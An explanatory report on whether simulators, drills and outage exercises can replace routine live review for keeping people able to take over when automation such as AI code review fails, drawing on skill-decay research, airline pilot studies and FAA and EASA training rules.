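# Simulators, drills and outage exercises as alternatives to routine live review

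## What is fallback skill, and why practise it away from live work?

Simulators, drills and deliberate outages let people practise a task that a machine normally does. Airlines, nuclear plants and software companies use them so that staff can take over when the automation fails. The other way to keep staff in practice is to have them check or decide real cases every day alongside the automated system.

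Code review is a simple example of the choice. In many software teams a colleague reads each proposed change before it joins the product, and an AI reviewer now often does part of that reading. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company that runs one such reviewer, Copilot code review, reported that on 4 June 2026 an average of 81.6% of review requests failed over 85 minutes, about 36,800 requests in all. The service had automatically installed a new version of a software component that was incompatible with the rest of the system. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the tool accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and more than 12,000 organisations run it on every proposed change.

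Most teams can wait out an 85-minute outage, but a longer one is harder to manage, and switching to another supplier does not always help. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at about the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that some of the Grok disruptions lasted about three and a half hours and found no confirmed common cause. Outages of single services are common, as Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway*, but it is unusual for all three to fail together.

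Suppose an AI reviewer is unavailable and the team cannot wait for it to return. An engineer who has spent a year approving changes the AI had already checked must now find the errors alone. Did that engineer need to keep handling live cases unaided all year, or would regular practice elsewhere have worked as well? Gan and Gan (2026) start from almost the same situation in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They imagine an organisation whose policy is that experienced staff will review changes if the checker goes down, and ask what establishes that those staff can still recognise the errors.

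### Terms

Fallback skill is the ability to do a task to a stated standard when the automation that normally does it is unavailable or wrong. The second case is easy to forget because nobody announces an outage when a checker keeps running on work that has drifted outside what it can handle.

In routine live review, people check or decide real cases as part of their ordinary work, alongside or after an automated system. For example, a radiologist rules on what an algorithm has flagged, or an underwriter signs off a risk that a model has scored.

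A simulator is a device or program that reproduces a task, including how the system responds, so that people can practise without real consequences. A drill is a planned rehearsal of the response to a specified failure, and it may need no special equipment. In an outage exercise, staff deliberately switch off or disconnect part of a live system, so a mistake can have real effects.

Transfer of training is the effect of practice in one setting, here the exercise, on performance in another, here the real task. Fidelity is how closely a simulator or drill matches the real task in equipment, behaviour or mental demands. A simulator can match the task closely in one of these respects and poorly in another. For example, printed pictures look nothing like a control room but may pose the same diagnostic puzzle.

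### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The classic account of why fallback skill is a problem is psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate the parts of the job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong. However, operators gained and kept their skill by running the plant by hand. Automating the ordinary work therefore removes the practice they need for the rare takeover.

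Bainbridge described this loss separately for physical and cognitive skills. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially fine timing, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may now perform like a novice. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which requires more skill than normal operation.

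Mental skills are similar. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and an operator's working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback. People retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants, which were monitored by former manual operators, relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Something similar could happen in software, where many of the people now reviewing AI-written code learned to write code themselves.

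Good automation therefore makes the problem worse, because a system that fails every day gives its operators plenty of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it left open how quickly each kind of skill fades. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited three fields that rely heavily on technology and reported that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

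Gan and Gan have since modelled part of the argument mathematically. In their model, human skill and an automated checker both supply evidence about whether an error is present. Over the range they study, a better checker reduces the number of additional errors that an extra unit of human skill would catch while the checker is working. An organisation that weighs its costs correctly will therefore pay for less practice, even if nobody is careless. In their illustration, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors on a normal day and 75.0% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a strong checker detects 99.3% and 21.5%, respectively. Rebuilding starts at once, and after ten periods the two organisations' detection rates are about 6 percentage points apart. These percentages come from a simulation with chosen parameters, so they don't predict the size of the effect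 for any real team.

Some systems don't need a human fallback. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds and without warning, no operator can respond in time, so the response must be automatic. Gan and Gan add that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second checker or can safely delay the decision. Fallback skill matters most when the work has to continue and a person has enough time to act.

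Bainbridge suggested both remedies still under discussion. One was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was "laughable", she wrote, then the plant must provide simulator practice. Some operators seem to have preferred manual control. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual.

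### What live review does besides keeping people in practice

Live review serves at least three purposes: it catches errors in current cases, it may maintain the reviewer's skill, and it keeps staff informed about what is going on. Exercises are a direct alternative to live review only for maintaining skill.

A simulator session catches no errors in real work. Whether people are still needed to catch them depends on how well the automation performs alone, which can differ between cases in the same company. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that selects low-risk code changes and lets them into the product without human review. According to Houck's summary in *What are code reviews even for?* (2026), RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and landed over 331,000. Engineers later reversed these about a third as often as other changes, and the rate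 of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high. Because RADAR selects low-risk changes, lower rates are expected and do not establish that it reviews better than a person would. They do suggest that human review of those changes was catching little that mattered.

Keeping staff informed is a separate matter. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, a study at Microsoft, found that developers reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviews also spread knowledge and made teams more aware of each other's work. The RADAR paper acknowledges that automatic review gives up some of these benefits. It finds the trade-off favourable for now, but warns that this may shift as automation covers more changes.

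Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for the operator's sense of the present state of the plant. It consists of the predictions and decisions the operator has already made about the process, and it takes time to build up. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. A person can be highly skilled and still lack it entirely. Gan and Gan likewise distinguish an expert who has not followed the current situation from a reviewer whose competence has declined, and both from a reviewer who simply defers to the machine. An engineer cannot learn from last month's simulator session what colleagues merged this morning. A team that stops reviewing live changes will need some other way to keep track of them, perhaps a handover briefing or time to read up on recent changes before taking over.

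Live review may not preserve skill, because approving an answer is a different activity from producing one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight needs, because people who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention and get fewer chances to look for evidence or work through a problem. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its support comes from research on other kinds of automation. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, and found that AI is moving human reviewers towards high-level concerns such as design and intent. That may be a sensible use of their time, but a reviewer who mostly judges design gets little practice at finding the faulty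 line, which humans must do again when the AI reviewer goes down.

"Live practice" can mean either checking the machine's work or doing the work without the machine. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the second, with staff regularly performing the underlying task without AI and rotating between assisted and unassisted versions.

### The case for live work and the case for exercises

Live work is attractive mainly because the stakes are real and the cases vary without anyone having to guess in advance which ones to include. Gan and Gan accept that designed exercises may replace routine work as a source of skill, but note that somebody has to check, for each task, whether the exercises reproduce the range of cases that routine work brings.

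Live work gives reviewers few failures to practise on. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 changes a week and one change in a thousand contains a serious error that the AI has missed. The reviewer will meet such an error about once every 20 weeks, and may not notice it, partly because attention is hard to sustain. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened.

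Live practice also reduces output when the machine is better at the job. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how much of its work to route through people who perform worse than the AI when unaided. In the model, involving these workers lowers production today, and if they cannot leave for another employer, the only return is the skill they will have when the AI fails. The loss is smallest for workers whose ability is close to the AI's, which suggests that live practice will sacrifice more output as AI improves and the gap widens.

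Exercises have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to live work. An instructor can present the same rare fault ten times in an afternoon. The instructor also knows the right answer, so can tell the trainee at once what went wrong. A mistake in a simulator harms nobody. But the conditions are artificial. Staff usually know that they are in an exercise and that something is about to fail. The organisers choose the faults, and Bainbridge objected that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen.

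Drills can also be mixed into live work by planting known errors and checking whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues propose this, with missed errors triggering rest, rotation or retraining. It gives reviewers more errors to find without taking them away from the job. Bainbridge thought a similar idea, artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, would be a mistake because they would stop trusting the system. Her warning may apply less where reviewers know about the planted errors and learn afterwards which ones they were.

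### What would have to be true for exercises to suffice

Exercises could replace live work as the source of fallback skill if staff practised the right skills, often enough, in a form that carries over to the real task, and at a cost the organisation could accept. All four conditions must be met. For example, a cheap monthly drill is of little use if staff practise the wrong skills.

The skill people need depends on the failure. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator was enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, while fast and accurate reactions required a high-fidelity one. Simple pictures could train people to recognise faults visible on a steady control panel, but faults that show up as changes over time needed a dynamic simulator. Recognition training was not enough to teach people how to choose a remedy or deal with an unknown fault. Rehearsing the outage procedure (whom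 to call, which service to restart) is therefore poor preparation for an engineer who has to find a bug in unfamiliar code while the AI reviewer is down.

How often people must practise depends on how fast the skill fades and how long it takes to restore. In a worked example with invented numbers, Gan and Gan set the required skill level at 1 and assume that staff lose 10% of their skill each period and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who start at 1 when the checker fails fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at or above 1 throughout, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. Retraining that begins after the failure can't improve the decisions made before it takes effect, so staff must practise beforehand, and enough to raise their skill above the required level.

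Carry-over is the condition organisations can most easily assume without checking. The relevant measure is how well people do the task unaided, on cases they have not seen before, after a realistic interval. Attendance records and training hours do not establish carry-over, as Gan and Gan point out, and neither does a good score obtained with the AI switched on.

Exercises require equipment, instructors and hours away from production, and outage exercises also risk breaking something that customers are using. An organisation can weigh this against the time it saves on live review. But it should not count the whole saving if its reviewers were also catching errors or keeping the team informed, because it will then have to arrange for those separately.

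## Which skills fade without practice, and how fast?

Skills fade at very different rates, so no single interval suits all fallback practice. The best-known meta-analysis, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), pooled 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped doing it and later took a retest. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarised their figures and reran part of the analysis.

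Studies of this kind measure loss in standard deviations:

d = (average score at the retest − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation of the scores

At d = −1, someone who was average at the end of training would now rank at about the 16th percentile of the original group.

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. The correlation between the length of the gap and d, the change in performance in standard deviations, was −0.51. But the loss did not rise steadily. It averaged 1.01 after one to seven days, 0.65 after 29 to 90 days and 1.39 after 91 to 180 days. People don't get better by waiting, so the studies with short gaps probably used different tasks from those with long ones. When Tatel kept only older studies of skills with a physical component, the loss in accuracy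 within a week fell to 0.13. About half of Arthur's results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2% from gaps of more than a year, so the long-term estimate is uncertain.

### Thinking, handling, accuracy and speed

In the 1998 analysis, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. One likely reason is that long practice makes hand movements automatic, whereas in a cognitive task people still have to recall the next step and keep track of where they are. Older spaceflight experiments found a similar difference. *The Doing*, Gawron's 2019 review of retention research, quotes a 1972 study in which continuous control of a spacecraft held up fairly well for three months without practice, while performance of procedures was much worse after only one month.

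The 1998 gap between accuracy and speed was even wider, at 1.02 for accuracy and 0.33 for speed. Arthur and colleagues had expected this, because learners often reach their best accuracy early in training and think they have mastered the task. Tatel is more cautious about the comparison, because people can keep up their speed by accepting more errors. A drop in accuracy may therefore partly reflect how they approached the retest.

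The newer evidence shows a smaller difference. The journal version of Tatel's review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on skills with a physical component. People lost an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month in accuracy and 0.06 in speed. Without use, they lost half of their training gains in about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. In the dissertation, the two monthly rates were too close to separate statistically, and the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results, so the average is a poor guide to any one job. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) likewise concluded that definitive answers on how much skill survives disuse "remain elusive".

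### Airline pilots with the automation off

Airline pilots are a closer match for the problem of fallback skill, because they keep working while automation does much of the task. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flight hours, in a simulator at NASA. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away.

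The researchers varied how much help the pilots had. On some runs the autopilot flew, but only during the arrival. On others the pilots steered by hand, following a flight director, which displays steering commands, while an automatic system handled the thrust. On the "raw data" runs they flew from the basic instruments, with neither autopilot nor flight director. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or letting the course indicator reach the end of its scale. The table gives the share of assignments with an error.

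| Phase and type of error | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: sideways position | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: glide path | – | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | – | 6% | 13% |
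| Missed approach: speed | – | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0% | 6% |

The differences on the arrival and approach were not statistically significant. The difference in speed errors on the missed approach was significant, but the paper contradicts itself about which condition was worse. It was the flight-director runs according to the text, but the raw-data runs according to the table, which this report follows. Either way, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments is a weak spot in a skill that Casner and colleagues describe as mostly intact. Still, the 16 pilots mostly stayed on course and at the right height, although only 2 of them said they ever practised on raw data.

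The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which none of them practised in ordinary flying. All but one could still tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But 44% misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, 38% flew the wrong heading afterwards, 25% failed to set the final approach course and 19% descended below the permitted minimum. The pilots missed 16% of altitude assignments but no speed assignments. Only one completed the exercise without an error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but made mistakes when they stopped checking the chart and working out what came next.

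The pilots also had to recognise failed instruments, with the aircraft's warning system secretly disabled. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 said something was wrong, but only 69% compared it with another altimeter and 75% strayed from their altitude. With a faulty heading indicator, 63% cross-checked and 56% diagnosed the fault. When the airspeed system was blocked, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four or more times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better, possibly because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

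These results don't measure decay directly, since nobody had tested the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft. The copilot, who worked for the researchers, also held back the advice a real colleague would give. The study does offer a clue about whether watching the automation maintains a skill. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow the flight closely while the computer navigates may keep the skill. That is plausible, but with only 16 pilots, it is just as possible that inattentive pilots do worse at everything.

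### Recent flying and total experience

Hand-flying skill seems to fade without practice, even in experienced pilots. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a manual instrument approach on raw data. The group included captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. The long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flight hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

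An earlier experiment by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had about 15,000 flight hours each but only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The first officers had about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. On a manual approach, 26% of the captains went outside the licensing limits, compared with 7% of the first officers.

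Ebbatson had already found the same pattern in 2009 in a large set of manual-flying data. Haslbeck and colleagues report that, in that work, flying in the few weeks before the test mattered more than total career hours. Casner and colleagues cite a 2010 journal paper by Ebbatson and colleagues on this relationship for the view that the loss in hand-flying amounts to "rustiness", with few errors serious enough to matter in operation.

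These studies compared pilots who had more recent practice with pilots who had less, so they cannot show whether only live flying keeps the skill up. Testing that would require giving one group extra flights and another group the same number of extra simulator approaches, which none of the studies did. In the study of 57 pilots, everyone attended four simulator events a year, but the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying in their last two sessions, while the captains had spent theirs more on operational decisions. Some of the first officers' advantage may therefore have come from the simulator. They were also 20 years younger on average and flew a much smaller aircraft.

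Haslbeck and colleagues nevertheless attribute the difference to everyday flying, because over longer periods the two groups normally receive the same training. They may be right that four sessions a year, shared among many topics, cannot make up for a lack of landings. That would support more manual flying in the simulator as much as more live flying. *Flying the Needles* recommends either training aimed at manual skills or schedules that mix long-haul and short-haul work.

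Older military research is also divided. Gawron describes a 1967 comparison in which pilots who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies than pilots with regular flying duties, and the gap was wider after two years. But a 1973 survey of Army aviators suggested that excusing people from flying and then giving them refresher training would produce better-qualified pilots at lower cost. The survey relied on the aviators' own reports, so it is weak evidence of how well they flew.

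### The shape of the curve

To see how a skill declines, researchers have to test the same people more than once. Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983) did this for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*. They began with 42 newly licensed private pilots, and 21 remained at the last check. One examiner scored the same manoeuvres each time in the same type of light aircraft.

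The pilots' average error rate across 27 tasks was about 9% when they qualified, roughly 28% after 8 months, 38% after 16 and 42% after 24. More than half of the two-year increase had happened by the first recheck. Their skills might have declined faster without the checks, because each one involved about three hours of flying, which gave them some practice.

Extra training delayed the loss of skill. One group had about 40 hours of instrument training before the 8-month check, and its error rate rose by only 5.8 percentage points, compared with 26.6 in a group with no further training. Over the next eight months the trained group flew much less, and its error rate rose by another 21.5 points. At the 8-month check, the benefit extended to tasks the course had not covered, such as forced landings. The trained group did better on all nine of these tasks than a group that had barely begun the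 course.

Pilots lost some skills much faster than others. On the day they qualified, they got 94% of the items right when landing at an airfield without a control tower, but two years later they got 51%. Their score for handling an engine failure fell less, from 92% to 77%. Their score on the pre-takeoff engine check barely changed, from 100% to 94%, because they had a checklist to read from. Scores tended to fall most on tasks that combined thinking with control of the aircraft.

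Childs and colleagues also asked the pilots to predict how they would do at the 8-month check. The pilots' predictions were moderately accurate overall but poor for individual tasks. Written test scores had no significant relationship with errors in the air.

A smaller laboratory experiment produced the same kind of curve. Wijlens (2019), in *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, trained 38 beginners to keep a simulated aircraft level and retested them over six months. They lost skill fastest at the start, and relearned it faster than they had first learned it. The 2025 meta-analysis fitted a straight line, with a constant loss per month, but it averaged across hundreds of different tasks. The repeated tests are a better guide to the shape of the decline for planning practice, and they suggest that the first few months matter most.

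These were new pilots and complete beginners, and how well people learn a skill strongly affects how long they keep it, so experts may lose less. In one small study that Gawron describes, naval aviators who had not flown for a year did only slightly worse at simulated carrier landings than those still flying, and a second year away made no further difference.

### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

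The most discussed evidence on AI comes from Poland, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Four centres introduced AI detection tools at the end of 2021 and then, as The Hospitalist explains, randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without them. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tools were introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

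The share of unaided colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, HMP Global Learning Network). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. A commentary published with the study, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

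*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), sets out several problems that critics have since raised with the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, when they do most of their looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become worse at the job. In July 2026 Margondai and colleagues still regarded it as a single contested observational study.

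Even if the fall is real, disuse does not explain it well. The doctors were still performing colonoscopies, some without AI, and three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill they are using. A change in habits seems at least as likely, since they may have come to expect the software to point things out. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance. If so, regular live work with occasional unaided cases did not prevent the problem, and scheduling more of it might not either.

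### What to practise, and how often

People should spend most of their practice time on work that needs judgement and memory. The airline pilots could still operate the old navigation equipment but needed practice in keeping track of the flight and cross-checking instruments. For code reviewers, the equivalent is probably working out what a change is supposed to do and finding where it goes wrong. For tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, a good checklist may help more than frequent rehearsal.

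An annual exercise looks too infrequent for most of these skills. The private pilots had lost much of their skill by eight months, and in the spaceflight experiment performance on procedures was already declining after one month. US flying rules also vary by task, allowing a gap of almost two years for solo flying in clear conditions but only six months for flying on instruments. Monthly practice would be a sensible starting point for procedures that people must carry out from memory, with practice every two or three months for diagnosis. These intervals are guesses from other fields, as none of these studies followed code reviewers or anyone in a similar desk job.

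Short sessions may be enough. In Tatel's analysis, even occasional use of a skill reduced the monthly loss of accuracy by about 0.06 standard deviations. Relearning is also quick. In a 1971 study that Gawron cites, rusty commercial pilots needed 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to regain their proficiency. A team that can postpone its decisions for a day could therefore leave longer gaps between sessions and run a refresher when the automation fails.

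People judge their own weaknesses badly, so an organisation should use tests to decide how often reviewers need to practise. It could ask reviewers to find known errors without AI at one, three and six months after their last unaided session, and see when their scores fall below the required standard. Different people should take each test, because taking a test is itself practice.

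## How do airlines keep up flying skill in simulators?

Regulators set how often airline pilots must practice, and most of the practice takes place in a full flight simulator, a copy of one aircraft type's cockpit, usually on a moving platform. The US rules are the easiest to follow because they list nearly every exercise.

### One training cycle

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires a captain to have passed a proficiency check, a flying test with an examiner, within the past 12 months. The captain must also have had either a check or an approved simulator course within the past six months. Under the FAA's *Proficiency checks* rule, other pilots have twice as long. They can also stay qualified on simulator courses alone if they complete one every year and at least every second one is line-oriented, meaning it imitates ordinary airline flights.

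A captain on a US jet who takes a proficiency check in January needs another session by July, which can be a training course at many airlines. The course includes at least four hours at the simulator's controls, with a briefing before and after. The airline can use the time for the manoeuvres from the check or for line-oriented training, in which a full crew flies two typical flights and handles abnormal events and emergencies. Recurrent training for jet pilots also includes a quiz and 24 hours of ground instruction, unless the FAA approves fewer hours. eCFR's *Training Program*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lists these requirements. A session counts as on time if the pilot completes it up to a month early or late.

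Some exercises are required less often. Every 24 months, pilots must practise slow flight, flying with unreliable airspeed readings, and recovering from a full stall and from an extreme attitude. They must also fly an instrument departure and arrival by hand. Every 36 months, they must practise recovering from a bounced landing. Airlines must use a simulator for all of these exercises unless the FAA grants an exception. They must also use one for windshear training, which prepares pilots for a sudden change of wind that is most dangerous near the ground.

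The January check has its own list in the eCFR. The table gives the main items for a captain who is already qualified.

| Part of the check | What the captain must do | Can the examiner waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Normal, on instruments, in a crosswind, and with an engine failing after it is too late to stop | No |
| Rejected takeoff | Stop during the takeoff run | Yes |
| Departure and arrival | Follow a clearance using the navigation equipment | One of the two |
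| Instrument approaches | A normal precision approach, one by hand with an engine out, and two kinds of non-precision approach | No |
| Missed approach | Abandon two approaches and climb away | No |
| Steep turns | One in each direction | Yes |
| Stall prevention | Three recoveries at the first warning | Two of the three |
| Landing | Normal, in a crosswind, and with half the engines out | No, but the captain may omit the half-power landing if it went well last time |

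The examiner also keeps choosing system failures and emergencies, such as a fire or a loss of cabin pressure, until satisfied that the captain knows the procedures. The examiner assesses the captain's judgement throughout, including in situations with no set procedure.

This tests emergencies thoroughly but requires little ordinary hand flying. Pilots must fly only one of the listed instrument approaches by hand, and they do so with a failed engine. They have to complete the hand-flown departure and arrival only once every two years. An airline can schedule more, but the minimum allows a long gap between sessions for a skill that seems to depend on recent practice.

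A captain can fail a manoeuvre and still pass the check. The examiner can stop to give extra training, then have the captain repeat that manoeuvre and any others that seem doubtful. If the captain still can't reach the standard, the airline is not allowed to use them as a pilot until they pass a check. Passing a check can also replace some of the recurrent flight training, so training and testing partly overlap.

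### Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days

US airline pilots must also meet a recency requirement. Section 121.439 of the federal aviation regulations, in eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, requires a pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days.

All three can take place in a simulator. The FAA grades full flight simulators from A to D, with D the most demanding, and accepts level B or higher for this purpose. Each required crew seat must have a qualified person in it, and the session must run like a normal flight. The instructor can't save time by using the simulator's controls to move the aircraft back to the start of the approach.

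A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, in either the aircraft or a simulator. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. One landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limit the airline may use, and one must end in a full stop. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient or asks for more.

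Long-haul pilots commonly regain landing currency in a simulator, because several pilots share one landing on each flight. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes this as routine for international relief pilots, and many domestic pilots had to do it during the pandemic.

The FAA therefore accepts simulator landings as a full substitute for real ones, at least for keeping a qualified pilot current. However, three landings is a low minimum. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains who were making more than three times as many, and some still strayed outside the licensing limits on a manual approach. The requirement also covers only takeoffs and landings, and sets no minimum for hand-flown approaches. It helps identify pilots who have hardly flown, but meeting it doesn't establish that a pilot is in good practice.

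### From a fixed list to evidence-based training

With a fixed list, every pilot practises the same manoeuvres, including ones they already fly well. Since 1990 the FAA has offered airlines a voluntary alternative, the Advanced Qualification Program. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, airlines in the programme use data to adjust their training to their own circumstances. For example, an airline whose crews often mishandle one kind of approach could spend more simulator time on it. FlightGlobal also reports that these airlines must combine technical skills with management skills such as leadership and communication.

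In evidence-based training, airlines build scenarios from operational data and grade pilots on general competencies instead of each manoeuvre. FlightGlobal lists nine competencies: flying by hand, flying with the automation, following procedures, using technical knowledge, managing workload, making decisions, communicating, leading and working in a team, and keeping track of what is going on (situational awareness).

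The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Oversight guidance for the transition to EBT Implementation (Baseline)* (2025) describes how an airline moves to the full version of evidence-based training (EBT). The programme assumes 48 simulator hours per pilot over three years, but an airline may go as low as 36 if it can show that safety is equivalent.

Airlines start with at least three years of a mixed programme that combines the new method with the older checks. They also need two years' experience of checking that instructors grade alike, and one year of using their training and safety data to adapt the scenarios. After the change, one complete training module replaces one of the airline's proficiency checks. Each module has an evaluation phase, a manoeuvres phase that still includes some mandatory items, and scenario-based training.

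Under EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024), the instructor observes the pilots, takes notes, matches each observation to a competency, and then assesses the root cause and gives a grade, normally from 1 to 5. Suppose a first officer skips a step after an engine failure. The instructor might find that the first officer knew the procedure but was trying to do too many things at once, and have them practise workload management with a different fault. Under a fixed list, the obvious remedy would be to repeat the engine failure. A pilot who finishes below the minimum standard gets further training and can't return to passenger flights until they reach it.

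Grading competencies is demanding for instructors, who can fairly easily agree whether a pilot stayed within 100 feet of an altitude but have more trouble agreeing whether the pilot's situational awareness deserves a 2 or a 3. EASA therefore tells airlines to have instructors grade recorded flights, scripted videos or case studies with known answers, and to measure how well they agree. The tests should cover every competency at two or more levels over three years. Instructors whose grades are far too strict or too lenient need more training before they assess pilots again, unless there is a good explanation, such as teaching mostly pilots who are already struggling.

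EASA sets no minimum level of agreement, though. It expects each airline to improve over time, which is a reasonable way to run a programme but makes grades from different airlines hard to compare.

### The results so far

The most impressive figures come from Salient, a firm that works with about 90 airlines on training. Halldale's *EBT Review Reveals What Really Works in Pilot Training* (2025) reports a presentation by Salient's chief executive, Michael Varney, based on reviews that included data on 8,000 pilots and 1,000 instructors. At one airline, the share of pilots failing checks fell from 3.4% to 0.4% as soon as it introduced evidence-based training. Some airlines had up to 90% fewer failures and repeated sessions. More than 90% of pilots said the training improved their confidence and competence.

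These numbers are weak evidence that pilots fly better. Salient has a commercial interest in the method, and Varney presumably chose the airlines with the most striking results. Failures also fell suspiciously fast. Pilots can't have become much more skilled on the day the programme started, so most of the immediate drop probably came from a change in how they were assessed. One customer apparently had the same worry and told Varney that the airline couldn't be doing it right because nobody was failing any more.

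A better sign is that another airline's runway safety incidents on real flights fell by 65–70% within three years. Varney says the airline deliberately worked on the causes. But this is one airline with no comparison group, and it may have changed other things at the same time.

Varney said airlines tend to drift back towards old-style checking during the first two or three years. He said instructors remain nervous about grading non-technical skills, and some arrive at debriefings without a clear idea of what the pilots should learn. The second simulator day should be for intensive coaching, but his team saw "a lot of nothing". He also thought numerical grades were of little use without an explanation of what lay behind them, yet the method relies on grades to decide what to train next.

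As of 2026, the FAA had not endorsed competency-based training as a whole, though it supports the principles and has approved parts of it in Boeing's courses. About three-quarters of national regulators allow at least some of it. In a 2025 paper to the International Civil Aviation Organization's assembly, the United States and an international federation of pilots' unions objected that nobody had run trials comparing the method with conventional training, and that no data showed it to be equivalent or better. They also criticised the grading as too complex and inconsistent between instructors. FlightGlobal reported that an FAA advisory committee had called for research in November 2023, and that the agency planned to begin its review in 2026.

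The FAA is right about the missing trials, but the traditional list has not passed such a test either. *Pilot training review* (Fletcher, 2017), a literature review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, identified the evaluation of training courses as a gap in knowledge throughout a pilot's career. Supporters of competencies argue, plausibly, that modern aircraft can fail in too many ways to rehearse each one. A trial seems feasible. An airline could move half its crews to the new programme first, then give both halves the same unfamiliar failures, assessed by examiners who don't know which training each crew received.

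### Hand flying on ordinary flights

Besides simulator training, regulators want pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013), a safety alert to airlines, reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA warned that constant use of the autopilot and automatic thrust doesn't reinforce manual skills and could leave pilots less able to recover quickly when the aircraft gets into trouble.

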